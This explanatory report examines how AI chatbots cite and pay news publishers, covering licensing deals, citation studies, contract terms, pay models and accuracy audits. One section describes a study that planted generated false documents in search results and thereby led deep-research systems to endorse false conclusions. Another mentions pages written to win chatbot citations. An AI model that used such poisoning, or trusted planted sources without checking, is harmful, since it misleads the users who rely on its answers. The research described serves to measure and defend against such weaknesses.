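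OpenAI may simply have signed deals with publishers that any search engine would cite often. BuzzStream's *Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations?* gives this warning about its own finding that seven of the ten most-cited news sites are OpenAI partners. Relevant Audience's *Research finds ChatGPT's own search index gives licensed publishers no advantage* describes tests by another company, Resoneo, which found that licensed and unlicensed sites in ChatGPT's search index were similar in format, length and freshness. Resoneo inferred this from web traffic, without confirmation from OpenAI. ChatGPT could still favour partners when it chooses among the results.

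Citing sources more often does not mean answering more accurately. In Suzgun and colleagues' test of six chatbots, GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8% of answers but ranked fifth for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often and ranked third.

AI companies can credit news sources without a licence. According to *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026), no major Canadian publisher has a licensing deal like those in the United States and Britain. Bridgman and Owen asked four chatbots about 140 Canadian articles. The answers linked to a Canadian news site 52% of the time but named a Canadian source in the text only 28% of the time. When the researchers asked for sources directly, the chatbots named them in 74% to 97% of answers, depending on the model. The researchers conclude that the chatbots' usual failure to name sources is a design choice.

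### What happens when a retrieved page is wrong?

Models sometimes give wrong answers even when they have the right text, as in the earlier test with updated medical guidelines, but they are far less accurate when the text is wrong.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that carry out many searches and write a long report. For each of 100 research tasks, the team chose a false conclusion and generated documents that supported it, in the style of a paper, news story, blog or social media post. Without these documents, no report endorsed the false conclusion. When the team added just one to the search results, an average of 54.7% of reports endorsed it. The document's position made little difference, with a rate of 66.2% when it was near the top of the results and 64.5% when it was near the bottom.

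The models could recognise these documents as misleading when asked to check them. The team kept only documents that five models had all judged false, and three of those models then powered the open-source research systems that were misled. Evidently the systems did not check each source during their research. Instructing them to verify evidence reduced the problem, as did separately checking the finished report, but neither eliminated it.

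People seem to be better than models at handling false search results. For *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built an artificial web of 15,476 articles about invented people and events, so that no model could answer from memory. A single false article at the top of the search results cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%, while the accuracy of a small group of people using the same search tool fell from 98% to 93%. GPT-5 made almost no extra searches after the false article appeared. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so current models may check more carefully, though Zhu and colleagues found the same weakness in newer ones.

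Models give some weight to a claim's source. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models on pairs of conflicting statements about an invented person, place or product, with each statement attributed to an invented source. The models' answers generally favored government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also favored newspapers with larger circulations. But repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference.

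None of these invented newspapers had a record of accuracy, so the models were responding to the kind of source and its popularity. Such a preference would give a careful newspaper no advantage over a careless one of the same size. An error that many websites copy could also outweigh a correction that appears once. Schuster and colleagues developed a training method that reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping most of the models' original preferences.

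A correction can also fail to reach the model. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that AI search tools often answer from search-result snippets without opening the pages. If a publisher corrects the body of an article but the search engine still shows the old snippet, a chatbot can repeat the mistake, even if the chatbot's owner has paid for the full text.

### What do the contracts require?

*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports about 280 licensing deals between rights holders and AI companies by April 2026. Most of the contracts are secret, and the disclosed terms mostly concern payment and how content is displayed. The *Washington Post* announced that ChatGPT would show summaries, quotes and links to its reporting. The *Guardian*'s deal covers short summaries and extracts with proper credit, as Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top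 newsbrands*.

| Term | What it would require | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | The AI company names and links to the publisher | Several announcements promise it |
| Usage reports | The AI company tells the publisher when it uses an article | Some publishers have negotiated reports or dashboards |
| Faithful answers | The AI company keeps misquotations and distortions below an agreed rate | *Time*'s partners intended accuracy but did not promise 100% |
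| Corrections and retractions | The publisher sends changes, and the AI company replaces the old text by a deadline | Not among the recurring terms that Kelly lists |
| Warranty of accuracy | The publisher promises that its articles are true and pays if they are not | Not among the recurring terms that Kelly lists |

The statement about *Time* comes from its chief operating officer, Mark Howard, who spoke to the Tow Center. An AI company couldn't honestly promise perfect answers, but it could promise to misquote a partner in no more than, say, 1% of answers. Publishers could enforce this with the reports they already ask for. Media and the Machine notes that some also want logs of the prompts that led a chatbot to use their articles. If the logs included the chatbot's answers, a publisher could check those answers against its articles.

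A correction clause is practical for retrieval, because the AI company can replace the stored page. News agencies already send their customers corrections and notices to withdraw a story. The same clause would do much less in a training deal, since deleting an article from a dataset doesn't remove what a trained model learned from it.

Publishers would probably refuse a broad warranty of accuracy. Early reports of a disaster are often wrong even when nobody is at fault, and the publisher can't control how a chatbot will use them. They would more readily promise to follow stated checking procedures and correct known errors within a day. But publishers may have little power to ask for anything in return. Pachal quotes a publishing executive who says that talks with AI companies have nearly stopped.

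### What does each form of payment reward?

| Payment | Volume | Freshness | Citation | Originality | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | When the parties set the fee | If the fee covers new articles | No | If it strengthens the seller's bargaining position | Only if the buyer checks before renewal |
| Pay-per-use | Yes, because more pages can attract more uses | Yes, for subjects in the news | If a citation triggers payment | Only if the buyer can't use a copy | Only if the search software favours accurate pages |
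| Pay-per-value | Only through pages that add something | If the buyer's score includes it | If the buyer's score includes it | Yes, if the score discounts what other pages offer | If the buyer's score includes it |
| Collective pool | If shares depend on length or use | If new articles get more use | If credited uses earn more | Only if the rules identify the original source | Only if members adopt an accuracy score |

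Any of these could reward correctness, but only if somebody measures it and, unlike Google in its pilot, tells publishers how it is measured. Volume, freshness and citations are much easier to measure, so publishers have more reason to pursue those.

#### Content written to be cited

Marketing firms already produce pages for chatbots to find. Something Inc.'s *The AI citation strategy* is a guide for businesses that will never get a licensing deal. Seer Interactive's *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search* reports that many older lists of recommended products lost ChatGPT citations in early 2026, while pages that mentioned "2026" gained them. One software comparison whose methodology Seer considered strong lost 73% of its citations in January. The figures don't show that the date caused the change, but a publisher who believes it did can add "2026" to an old page without checking its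 facts.

Under pay-per-use, such pages could also earn money. Suppose each use pays 0.2 cents. A machine-written page that costs 20 cents to produce breaks even after 100 uses, while a page that costs $200 because an expert checked it needs 100,000 uses. The careful publisher can compete only if it has other income or if the chatbot uses its page 1,000 times as often.

Copying an article costs little, and an AI system may cite the copy instead of the original. In a 2024 test described by the *Columbia Journalism Review*, ChatGPT was asked for the source of a quotation from a *New York Times* feature about whales. It credited a website that had plagiarised the whole article, so a payment for that citation would have gone to the plagiarist.

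Some publishers want influence more than money. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) describes one. Readers are unlikely to catch many of these sources, since *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

### What does an error cost?

Suppose a correct retrieval is worth 1 cent and a harmful error costs $1. If a source is wrong in a fraction e of its uses, and every error is harmful, each use is worth on average

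1 × (1 − e) − 100 × e = 1 − 101e cents.

This is zero when e is 1/101, or about 1%. A source with 0.5% errors is worth about 0.5 cents a use, and one with 2% errors is worth about −1 cent. Pay-per-use would pay them the same amount, as this example with 100,000 uses of each shows:

| | Source with 0.5% errors | Source with 2% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct uses | 99,500 | 98,000 |
| Harmful errors | 500 | 2,000 |
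| Net value | $495 | −$1,020 |
| Payment at 0.2 cents a use | $200 | $200 |

Both sources are at least 98% accurate, so a user who tried each a few times probably wouldn't notice a difference. The break-even error rate depends on how much harm errors do, and it rises to about 9% if only one error in ten is harmful. A 2% error rate might therefore be acceptable for restaurant opening hours but far too high for drug doses.

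The AI company may not bear all the harm from errors. If users suffer most of it and the company loses only 10 cents per error, the source with 2% errors is still worth 0.78 cents a use to the company. The company would make money by using a source that leaves its users worse off.

The value of a source also depends on what the chatbot would do without it. If the chatbot would otherwise answer from memory and be wrong 3% of the time, the source with 2% errors is an improvement worth about 1 cent a use. Declining to answer would be better still, because it costs nothing in this example. The assistants in the EBU's audit declined only 17 of 3,113 questions.

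### Could payments depend on accuracy?

#### Withheld payments

An AI company could hold back part of a publisher's fee until an auditor has checked a random sample of the publisher's claims that its chatbot used. Suppose the auditor checks 400 claims and releases the money if no more than four are wrong. A publisher with 0.5% errors would pass about 95% of the time, and one with 2% errors about 10% of the time. Reducing errors from 2% to 0.5% would raise the expected payment by about 85% of the withheld sum. If the extra fact-checking costs $50,000 a year, the company would need to withhold about $59,000 a year for the publisher to recover that cost.

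Auditing 400 claims at the earlier price of $10 each costs $4,000, which is reasonable for a large publisher but not for one that earns $1,000 from AI. Random samples can also miss rare but dangerous errors. If one claim in 10,000 gives a lethal dose, a sample of 400 has a 4% chance of including it. The auditor would need to check every dose that the chatbot uses often and sample the rest.

Buyers already make similar checks on newly commissioned expert data before they pay. News is harder to check because the publisher chooses the subject and the correct answer may not yet be known.

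#### Paid corrections

A correction can be worth much more than the article it corrects. If a chatbot uses a wrong dose from an article 1,000 times a day and each use causes $1 of harm, correcting the dose one day sooner prevents $1,000 of harm. A publisher paid 0.2 cents per use earns $2 from those 1,000 uses and nothing extra for reporting the mistake.

Paying for each correction would give a publisher a reason to make mistakes and then fix them. A safer contract would pay a fixed fee for sending corrections promptly and reduce it if an auditor found that the publisher had left known errors uncorrected. Paying per correction makes more sense when someone finds an error in another publisher's work. The AI company would also have to show that its answers changed, because a correction doesn't help users if the chatbot keeps using the old snippet.

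#### Liability

In the example, making a publisher pay $1 for every harmful error would tie its costs to the damage. At a fee of 0.8 cents a use, a publisher with 0.5% errors would keep 0.3 cents a use on average, and one with 2% errors would lose 1.2 cents. But a single lawsuit could ruin a small medical website, so careful publishers might stop covering dangerous subjects and leave them to anonymous websites that nobody can sue.

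The publisher should also not pay for errors the model introduced. If the AI company keeps the retrieved text with each answer, a reviewer can usually tell whether an error was already in that text. The model's errors hurt publishers even when the publishers aren't legally liable. According to BBC research cited by the EBU, 42% of adults would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors.

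Making AI companies liable for their answers would give them a reason to prefer accurate sources, check claims and decline more questions. *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026) reports that the EBU called in July 2026 for enforceable accountability for the accuracy of AI-generated news. Liability might not raise payments to careful publishers, since a company could reduce its risk by avoiding difficult subjects instead.

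### Who would judge accuracy?

An AI company that scores its own suppliers could use low scores to save money or to punish journalism it dislikes. A newspaper that investigates OpenAI would have reason to worry if OpenAI decided how much of the newspaper's fee to release.

An independent rating body would have its own interests too. The EBU has more experience than most organisations in judging AI answers about news, but its members are public broadcasters, and it wants regulators to consider how prominently AI assistants show them. Commercial publishers could reasonably object to such a body setting their pay.

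Even an honest judge can be wrong. When US regulators withdrew approval for a use of sacituzumab govitecan, the first website to report it would have contradicted the published guidelines. A judge who relied on those guidelines would have penalised that website and rewarded those that repeated the old advice. Publishers would learn that it is safer to agree with official sources, even when they are wrong.

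The risk is smaller for claims that anyone can compare with a record. An auditor can check a dose against the current drug label, a quotation against a recording, and a company's revenue against its accounts. In the EBU's audit, broadcasters asked AI assistants whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator. An auditor shouldn't set a newspaper's pay by how it answers that question, but could still check whether the newspaper quoted people correctly.

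A contract could limit audits to such claims, date each one so later events don't count against it, and let publishers see and appeal the results. The AI company could pay the full amount into a separate fund before the audit begins. Any money that publishers don't earn could pay for more fact-checking instead of going back to the company, so the company would have no financial reason to want low scores.
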